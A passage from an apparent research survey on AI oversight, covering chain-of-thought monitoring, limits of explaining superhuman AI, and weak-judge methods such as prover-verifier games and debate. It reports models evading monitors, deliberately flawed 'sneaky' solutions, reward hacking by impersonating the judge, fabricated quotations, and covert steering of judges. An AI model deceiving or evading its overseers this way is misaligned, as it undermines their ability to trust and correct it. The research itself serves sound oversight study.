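There is also a reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be honest on hard tasks. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word. If a task takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, just as most people need paper for long division. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind distinguish a chain of thought that is part of the computation in this way from one that justifies an answer the model could have reached without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models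 Struggle to Evade Monitors*, they made harmful tasks difficult enough that models needed to reason in writing. The models could learn to hide their intentions from a monitor only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against that monitor.

Chen and colleagues found that models were less likely to mention the hints they used on harder questions, which seems to conflict with this, but a hint removes the difficulty. A model that has seen "the professor favours A" can answer A without working anything out, however hard the question is, so it doesn't need to mention the professor. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used hints that took work to decode and found that the models' reasoning nearly always showed that they were using the hints.

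This gives less protection as models improve, because they can do more without writing anything down. A model two years newer than GPT-4o may need no written steps for a plan that GPT-4o could carry out only by writing out each step. Even when a model does have to write, only the model needs to be able to use its notes, so they may be in a shorthand that people find hard to read.

The protection also applies only to reasoning that the task requires. When a bank's AI writes to an applicant after assessing a loan, its decision no longer depends on what the letter says. An auditor who wants to know why the system refused the loan should therefore ask for its working as well as the letter.

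## Whether superhuman knowledge can be put in terms people grasp

An auditor who asks a bank's AI to show its reasoning may get an accurate record and still be unable to follow it. More study or better writing might fix that, but some of a very capable system's knowledge may be impossible to put in terms people grasp. If so, a rule that AI may act only on what its overseers understand would permanently prevent it from using that knowledge.

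### The case that it cannot be done

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that people will never understand some decisions of a superintelligent system. His example is a lending system that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. The bank could report all hundred with their weights, but that would be a copy of the model, and nobody would learn anything from it. Anyone could follow an explanation that named only the two most important facts, but the other 98 also counted, and a system that used only two might have decided differently.

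Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument. A decision, together with the model and data behind it, can be written as a string of N binary digits. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the string without losing anything relevant. There are 2ᴺ strings of N digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten them all. An AI could make only decisions it can explain briefly, but he advises against this because the AI would sometimes have to pass over the best decision.

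People might not be able to understand even a complete explanation. A chess program can show that sacrificing its queen forces checkmate in 12 moves, but other justifications may be too long for anyone to read. Engineers can in principle convert any network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but still not understand. Yampolskiy compares our position with that of a young child who asks where babies come from and is told that a stork brings them.

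### Whether the argument proves too much

An explanation can leave out nearly all the detail and still be accurate about what it covers. Meteorologists can't follow every molecule of air, but they can explain that it rained because cold air pushed under warm air, and use this to predict when the rain will stop. Economists can explain why a tax on sugary drinks reduced sales without knowing about each purchase.

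A short explanation of a loan decision can also be exactly true. Suppose applicants start with 650 points and need 600. One applicant loses 80 for her debt and 60 for a recent default, and the other 98 facts in her application can add at most 50, so she can't score above 560. The bank can truthfully write, "Your debt and your default were enough to rule you out, whatever else was in your application." If the other facts could add up to 150 points, she might have reached 660, and that sentence would be false. So whether a short, accurate explanation exists depends on the decision.

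Yampolskiy's definitions allow for this, since they require only that "certain decisions" have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. He concludes that no non-trivial explanation can be both, but that much stronger claim doesn't follow from the definitions.

The counting argument has a similar gap. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more without losing information, but that figure covers all possible strings, most of which have no pattern, whereas a network's decisions do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that networks handle new cases well to the extent that they have learned regularities from their training data, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. For example, an equation and a starting point can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions.

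Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given set of axioms. If decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He admits that translating decisions into mathematical statements may not preserve what the decisions are about. The argument also fails for explanations of behaviour, because the record of a program's run proves that it produces its output, and Gödel's theorem doesn't affect proofs of that kind. The theorem could at most prevent someone from proving that a decision was correct.

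The comparison with the weather also has a weakness, because an AI that has learned to get its plans approved might put the danger in the part of a plan that a summary leaves out, whereas nothing in the atmosphere arranges a storm that way. In the power-grid example, the harmful proposal differed from the sound one by a single number, so a summary could cover 99 per cent of it and omit the danger.

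How much an explanation can safely omit therefore depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob, the critic of ARC's plan, who holds that people can interpret a network only at some chosen scale of precision. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need much less detail than someone who must guarantee that it is safe.

### What the comprehensibility theorem proves

Arthur Charlesworth developed his comprehensibility theorem while studying whether people could understand software with full human-level intelligence, if such software can exist. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying the theorem implies that no agent can satisfy "a rigorous and deductive interpretation of the self-comprehensibility challenge". The theorem limits what any agent, human or AI, can establish about itself by strict deduction, but it doesn't prove that people can't understand advanced AI.

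It doesn't follow that people can't understand an AI, or that one AI can't understand another. The description also doesn't rule out agents learning about themselves by experiment, which is how people have learned most of what they know about their own brains. And it doesn't include the claim that the obstacle grows as a system becomes more capable.

Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself, which is a good reason to be wary of self-explanations. But a system's failure to explain itself doesn't prevent others from explaining it. Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it did arithmetic, and researchers still traced much of the real method themselves.

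### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposing view the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system that has learned to explain the world, provided the system belongs to a suitable class. The weak form holds that they can understand most of what is important. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, and aids such as external memory, so neither implies that an overseer could understand a plan quickly.

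The principle would be false if a machine used alien concepts, meaning concepts that affect what it does and that no amount of teaching could make understandable to a human. A machine may use many concepts that people don't have, but some of these wouldn't be alien because people could learn them, as children learn about negative numbers.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability, which studies models' internals to work out the algorithm a network has learned, depends on at least the weak principle. If the algorithm consisted mostly of alien concepts, researchers could measure everything perfectly and still be unable to explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a convincing refutation of the weak principle should lead the field to reconsider its direction. ARC could still continue its search for heuristic explanations, since people don't need to understand them.

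Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true, and they ask others to state it precisely and try to prove it. They suggest as a model the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind above some threshold could likewise understand any other mind of the same class. The physicist David Deutsch drew on the same result for a similar idea.

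The comparison supports the optimist's view less than it seems to, because a person can simulate a system without understanding it. A language model with 175 billion parameters performs roughly 350 billion arithmetic operations to produce a word. Someone doing one operation per second on paper would take about 11,000 years to work out the word, and still wouldn't know why the model produced it.

The strong principle is also hard to refute. If people fail to understand a system, a defender can say that they need more time or that the system is outside the class the principle covers, which nobody has defined yet. Experiments can only test narrower claims, such as whether particular people can learn particular concepts from a machine.

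### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The best-known experiment of this kind used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became much stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in the numbers that its network computes for each position. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v. If z⁺ stands for the network's numbers along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred, and z⁻ for those along a line it rejected, the weights had to satisfy

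v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻.

The concept had to score at least as high in the preferred line as in the alternative. Many lists of weights can meet this condition, so the researchers chose ones with a small total size, which sets most of the weights to zero.

Each candidate concept was a list of weights that might not correspond to anything useful, so the researchers tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from it. They trained this version on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers also removed concepts that already appeared in human games.

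They then tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players tried to solve some puzzles, studied others alongside AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new ones. All four improved. Together they solved about 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and about 24 of 52 afterwards.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that people can learn something new from a superhuman system, though they call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the players' improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. The players failed to learn one of the concepts, and they still got more than half of the final puzzles wrong.

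The filter also makes it hard to draw conclusions about AlphaZero's knowledge as a whole. Many of the discarded candidates were probably noise, but some may have been real concepts that were too difficult to teach even to another program. Such concepts would be the most likely to be alien to humans, but the grandmasters were never shown them.

The players learned from examples, like the students in Muggleton's experiment who saw reactions but not the rule. Their better moves show that they learned something, but not that they could put it into words. An overseer might need to do that to challenge a plan or warn a colleague.

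### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, has proposed naming such concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words will often misdescribe what a machine is doing. They suggest inventing words for machine concepts that people need to learn, and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

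Chess players already benefit from words like "zugzwang", which means a position in which a player would be safe if they could pass, but every legal move makes things worse. Beginners can learn the word from a few examples, then use it to spot and discuss such positions.

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated their proposal by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. They adjusted only the numbers in the model that represented each new word. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

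Both words stood for things people already understood, so the demonstration involved teaching human concepts to a machine. Teaching people a machine's concept is harder, because someone has to find out what the new word means to the machine and then explain it. As with "Z-scoring", inventing the word doesn't help by itself. A fair test would be to teach people a new word and see whether they predict the system's behaviour better than people who saw the same examples without the word.

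### Proofs that AI found and people simplified

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and experts could then try to understand the solutions. One problem concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT. An example is a list of requirements for a party, each offering three alternatives, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carla stays at home". The puzzle is to determine whether any guest list meets all the requirements. With n possible guests, there are 2ⁿ guest lists.

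Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It is the conjecture that every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero. If c were 0.1, for instance, every ten extra variables would double the minimum number of steps.

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the algorithm's running time is

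2 to the power of (n log log n / √log n).

The divisor √log n eventually grows faster than log log n, so for very large parties, doubling the work takes more and more extra guests. OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic released a refutation of its own. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

They made the proof simpler by not trying for the fastest possible algorithm. Any algorithm that beats 2ᶜⁿ for every fixed c refutes the hypothesis, even if it is slower than OpenAI's. Yampolskiy's choice between a complete explanation and an inaccurate one leaves out the option of proving a weaker result, which can be easier to follow and still entirely correct.

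A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another proof, 18 pages long, which they described as "elementary and self-contained". *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces their statement that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore approaches. Experts had therefore used AI to help them understand a result that AI had found.

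Experts have also simplified AI's work on other problems. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Song, Sanjeev Khanna and Aaron Putterman (2026), gives a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

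According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified and shortened the proof. Shortening a proof correctly is stronger evidence of understanding than restating it, because it requires knowing which parts the result depends on.

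### Checking a proof and understanding it

A mathematician can have good reason to believe a proof without understanding it. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a result about quantum computing and left a stronger version open. After an OpenAI model proved the stronger version, he wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, but "it will take me some time to digest it". Fortnow also had not verified the proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false, but he accepted the result. OpenAI has arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and another theorist, Ryan Williams, to verify and study that proof.

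A step that is obvious to people can also be hard to put in terms a computer can check. The Computational Complexity blog post *Complexity and Lean* (2026) discusses a well-known proof about algorithms that make random choices. One step is that a computer can carry out a few simple operations on strings of digits reasonably quickly. Experts find this so obvious that the blog's earlier account of the proof left it out, yet it is very complicated to prove in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs.

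Checking can also expose details that people skip. The same proof needs nᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where n is the length of the input. If k is 2, this fails for inputs of two, three or four digits, so those cases need separate treatment. A person can understand the idea of the proof without noticing these exceptions.

A successful check also covers only the exact statement given to the computer. For example, OpenAI's Lean proof about 3-SAT establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper does. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI released both a Lean proof for a computer to check and a conventional proof for people to read for its result on the equations of fluid flow.

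### Experts and everyone else

Specialists simplified these proofs. In November 2026 a blogger with a doctorate in physics used graduate-level material to roughly outline the 3-SAT refutation for general readers (Siggy (2026), in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*). Gergonne's passer-by could follow the puzzle about party guests and learn that a hypothesis about it is false, but that is much less than understanding why it is false.

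A lay reader who hears only that "AI has cracked 3-SAT" can also easily draw the wrong conclusions. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers had also used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. That argument no longer holds, but the problems may still be hard.

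Even experts may not be able to keep up. When Aaronson (2026) heard about the 3-SAT result, he wrote that he and his colleagues were still struggling to digest earlier results. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected in September 2026 to AI companies' use of unsolved problems as a benchmark. Tao published their declaration as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

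*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026) summarises a joint warning by 25 Fields medallists, which argues that solving problems is a means to conceptual understanding and a rough measure of it. Mathematicians normally discuss a new result, give talks on it and simplify it until graduate students or even undergraduates can learn it. Some ideas take decades or centuries to become widely used tools. The signatories say that companies have announced some AI solutions without leaving time to work out what is new in them. They also think that ideas from AI will not come alive unless mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

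Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that people without mathematical training increasingly use language models to write papers on problems they don't understand. He said the results are often unpleasant to read.

In his reply to the declaration, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that standards of understanding have always changed (Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026)). The classification of finite simple groups, a result about the basic building blocks of symmetry, took decades to prove, and the proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand some of what AI produces.

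Requiring only that a group of experts understand something between them is a reasonable standard when the subject isn't urgent. Comprehension audits would likewise let a team pass if its members collectively understood the work. But a group of experts is of little use to an overseer who has to approve a plan by the end of the day.

### Why mathematics is an easy case

These successes support explanatory optimism, but mathematics is unusually favourable to it. Its claims are exact, and a computer program such as Lean can check proofs and reveal mistakes made in simplifying them. People who simplify an account of a language model have to test it on examples, and may never try the one where it fails. Claims that an AI's plan is safe are not yet precise enough for a computer to check.

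The problems that AI has solved may also have relatively accessible solutions. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the result on Erdős's conjecture used existing methods, though apparently no one had used them on that problem before. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the mathematicians consulted, said that AI has an edge partly because it can explore difficult approaches for longer without becoming overwhelmed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggested to Scientific American that experts avoid problems with a reputation for being hard, and that AI will keep finding easy solutions to some of them. An AI could solve problems through persistence without having any concepts that people lack.

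The most important difference is that mathematicians can replace one proof with another. Mazor and Pass only had to prove that the hypothesis is false, not that OpenAI's model had reasoned as they did. An explanation of an AI's behaviour has to describe what the AI did, even if there is a simpler way to reach the same answer. For example, carrying the 1 is a correct way to add two numbers, but it doesn't explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku added them, because the model used a different method.

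## Experiments in which weaker judges check stronger systems

An overseer who can reliably tell an AI's good proposals from its bad ones may not need to know how the AI came up with them. Researchers have therefore tested whether a judge who is worse at a task than an AI system can still tell when the system is wrong. In many of these experiments, a weaker AI stands in for a human judge.

### Two ways for a judge to fail

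A checking procedure is complete if the judge accepts every correct answer, and sound if the judge rejects every incorrect answer, even when a skilled deceiver has written the argument for it. An answer is fully checkable only if the procedure has both properties. A useless judge could still satisfy one of them, by accepting every answer or by rejecting every answer.

Real judges make both kinds of mistake, so researchers measure how often. Suppose that a fraction p of an AI's proposed actions are bad, and that the judge accepts a fraction a of the good ones and b of the bad ones. The share of accepted actions that are bad is then

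pb / (pb + (1 − p)a).

Suppose an AI that runs a power grid proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are bad. At first its overseer accepts 90 per cent of the good actions and 30 per cent of the bad ones. Then the AI learns to write more persuasive explanations, and she accepts 80 per cent of the bad ones.

| | Good actions accepted | Bad actions accepted | Approval rate | Share of accepted actions that are bad |
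|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 855 of 950 | 15 of 50 | 87.0% | 1.7% |
| After | 855 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 89.5% | 4.5% |

The overseer has become almost useless, because 5 per cent of the actions would be bad with no overseer. A company that tracked only the approval rate would still see a small improvement. Training models on people's ratings had a similar effect in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

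Measuring b requires knowing which actions are bad, so most experiments use problems with known answers, such as school mathematics.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker judge could check. They adapted an earlier idea called the prover-verifier game, in which a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a small one (the verifier) scores them. Each round has the same steps:

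1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. They give the prover a different set of problems. Half the time they tell it to be helpful and solve the problem. The other half, they tell it to be "sneaky" and write a solution with a subtle flaw that leads to a wrong answer.
3. They reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that the verifier finds convincing. A convincing solution of the wrong kind costs the prover points, and so does any solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average.
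4. They add the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, to the verifier's training material. Then they train a fresh verifier and start the next round.

The verifier therefore keeps encountering the tricks that fooled its predecessors. In early rounds the sneaky prover wrote obvious nonsense, but by the fourth round its mistakes were harder to find. In one problem, two flatmates had to split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that cost $50 a gallon and covered up to 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution set out every step neatly but gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This led to an answer of four gallons instead of three, and $100 per flatmate instead of $75.

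As the rounds went on, a sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The method worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

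Kirchner and colleagues define soundness relative to provers of the same kind as the helpful one. A verifier that has learned to reject one model's misleading arguments may still accept those of a stronger model.

### Whether people could check the solutions

Kirchner and colleagues then asked whether solutions that a small AI could check were also easier for people to check. In the main test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made 15,983 judgments in all.

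The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew long and almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. In the prover-verifier game, by contrast, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the untrained model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

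The helpful prover wrote the wrong solutions in the main test, so they were mistakes rather than attempts to deceive. The evidence on whether people can spot deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute per solution. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues admit that learning or fatigue may have affected the results.

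If the decline was real, the training made honest solutions easier for people to check (better completeness) but also produced wrong solutions that people were more likely to miss (worse soundness). Anyone planning to use the method for important decisions would need to test properly whether soundness gets worse.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and about 80 per cent for the other model.

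Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax, because the prover had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. A mathematician might likewise solve fewer problems if all their rough work had to be presentable. The researchers suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to write up the solution.

Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver to get correct answers and then left it alone. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator meanwhile tried to get wrong answers past the verifier. On 1,024 new problems the results were:

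| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained with a version of the older method | 22.3% |

The tax had nearly disappeared. The comparison with the older method is less reliable, because Kim and Lee did not let that model reason before it wrote its proof, and they acknowledge that this may also have lowered its score. They used small models from 2023 and 2024. They showed that the translator kept the solver's answers, but they did not test whether people could check those answers more easily.

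Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful" because it gives the same final answer as the solver. This is a much weaker condition than faithfulness to the process that produced the answer. The translator could write a good derivation even if the solver had guessed. Such a derivation does no harm if the judge only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know why a bank's system refused a loan.

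### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that a judge hear two AI systems argue for opposing answers, whereas the judge in the prover-verifier game sees one solution at a time. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. If so, a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument could rely on the opposing system to point it out.

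Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Consultancy resembles asking a chatbot for advice.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments across five versions of such an experiment. Each question was a pair of statements about one of ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. One pair, for example, was about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had limited an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants started with a true general belief about their subject and half with a false one. They chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had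 three turns of up to 100 words.

The researchers also had weaker AI models judge the debates. The table includes three models to which they had given no prior beliefs.

| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| People, debate followed by a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
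| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Debate helped people, unlike consultancy. However, the debate group started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. If the two procedures were equally good, groups that small would still differ by nine points in final accuracy about one time in four by chance. The improvement within the debate group is therefore better evidence than the comparison between groups.

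Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions. For example, people who had read the debate about American policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People asked related questions were more accurate than before the debate, but not significantly better than guessing. The researchers point out that this group ended up about as accurate as people asked the question that was debated. But its true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from 13 points below theirs to 15 points above, so the data don't show that the benefit carried over.

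Even after a debate, people were wrong more than four times in ten. An overseer could do better by acting only on judgments that people felt sure of. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments of participants who read debates alone and those who later discussed them in groups, and found that 61 per cent were correct. Among judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were correct, but only 28 per cent of judgments met that threshold. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

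### Why AI judges gained less

Most AI judges in the experiment gained little or nothing from debate, and some got worse. One reason may be that they already knew most of the facts. To make the test harder, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to start from true or false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50 to 60 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when they had to reach a consensus, because copies in the minority tended to give way, and did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

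Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found conditions under which AI judges do benefit from debate. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. In the debate version, one model proposed a solution and a critic said whether it agreed. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic.

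Debate worked better than consultancy for three of five pairs of models. In those three, it reduced the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. So debate improved soundness with little loss of completeness. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

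In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. The judge also checked the solution less often when a critic was present, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests checking, before relying on debate, whether the critic is better than the judge at finding mistakes and whether the judge tests what the critic says.

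### Debate as a way to train models

In these experiments the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. A developer who used debate in training would reward models for winning, even when they won by exploiting the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems.

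They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge, which they did not train. In one version, the judge read the model's solution and decided alone. The model soon learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it added comments that impersonated the judge. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about nine in ten of its solutions did this. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

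In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution. The judge voted eight times, and the two copies split the reward in proportion to the votes, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than when it decided alone. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that model and the one trained with the judge alone.

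The difference in peak accuracy is small. After the peak, accuracy held up under debate but declined when the judge worked alone. This later difference matters more, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so does not know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply partly offset the harm.

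In another test, the critic was rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. It learned to do this only slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions when trained for that. An honest expert may therefore know the right answer and still fail to convince a judge who is stubborn or inconsistent.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, with less encouraging results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting how much it could reason.

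### True statements that steer the judge

A judge can reach the right verdict and still form a false impression of something else. Suppose two AIs debate whether a new limit on a power line is safe, and a grid operator judges the debate. The limit is safe, and the AI defending it wins using only true statements, but it picks ones that make the city's other power station look unreliable. The next time the operator has to choose between power stations, she leans towards the one the AI prefers.

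*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a debate in which one AI reports a probability at each step of a long computation. Its opponent can challenge any report, but the judge upholds the challenge only if the report is wrong by more than a set margin. The AI can therefore shift its reports slightly up or down without losing, and use the shifts to convey information about an unrelated matter. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes a further check for reports that keep erring in the same direction, which makes conveying information this way harder but gives the judge more work.

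Their model shows that the rules of one debate procedure allow such steering, but it doesn't show that any AI does it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that true statements can mislead an AI judge. AI judges had to catch out-of-date documents, and they caught fewer when the researchers added a line saying that no replacement was on record. The line was true because the record had a gap, but the judges had both the old and the new document in front of them.

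A comprehensibility test would not catch either problem. The judge understands each statement, and each statement is true.

### Checking without following the argument

A judge can sometimes verify a claim without understanding the argument for it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) call this verifiability without transparency. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, they worked out when it is possible for a person who has limited time and makes mistakes. The person asks for particular details and checks each one, rejecting the claim as soon as a check fails and accepting it after enough have succeeded.

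The method needs checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says. One example is checking the product of two large matrices, which are grids of numbers. If an AI claims that A multiplied by B is C, a person can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has at most a 1/32 chance, or about 3 per cent, of passing five independent checks.

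People also make mistakes. Suppose the person carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time. In the worst case, a wrong answer then has a 52 per cent chance of surviving one check and about a 4 per cent chance of surviving all five. A correct answer survives five checks at least 90 per cent of the time, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.90. With twenty checks, a wrong answer almost never survives, but a correct one is guaranteed only a 67 per cent chance of surviving. More checks therefore make the procedure sounder but less complete, and completeness falls faster if the person is tired and makes more mistakes.

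Random checks are much less useful when a single fault could be anywhere. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that has to meet many requirements. If it breaks only one of 200, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. The same difficulty arises with a harmful proposal for a power grid that differs from a sound one in a single number.

Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method with people. In simulations, one AI questioned another about its answers to difficult exam questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Users of the method must also supply the probability that each check exposes a false claim. A theorem gives this probability for matrices, but nobody knows how to calculate it for the claim that an AI's plan is safe.

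### What happens as the gap grows

A judge who can supervise a slightly stronger system may fail with a much stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly the chance of successful oversight falls as this gap widens. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an AI trying to defeat it, and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent.

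They used the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

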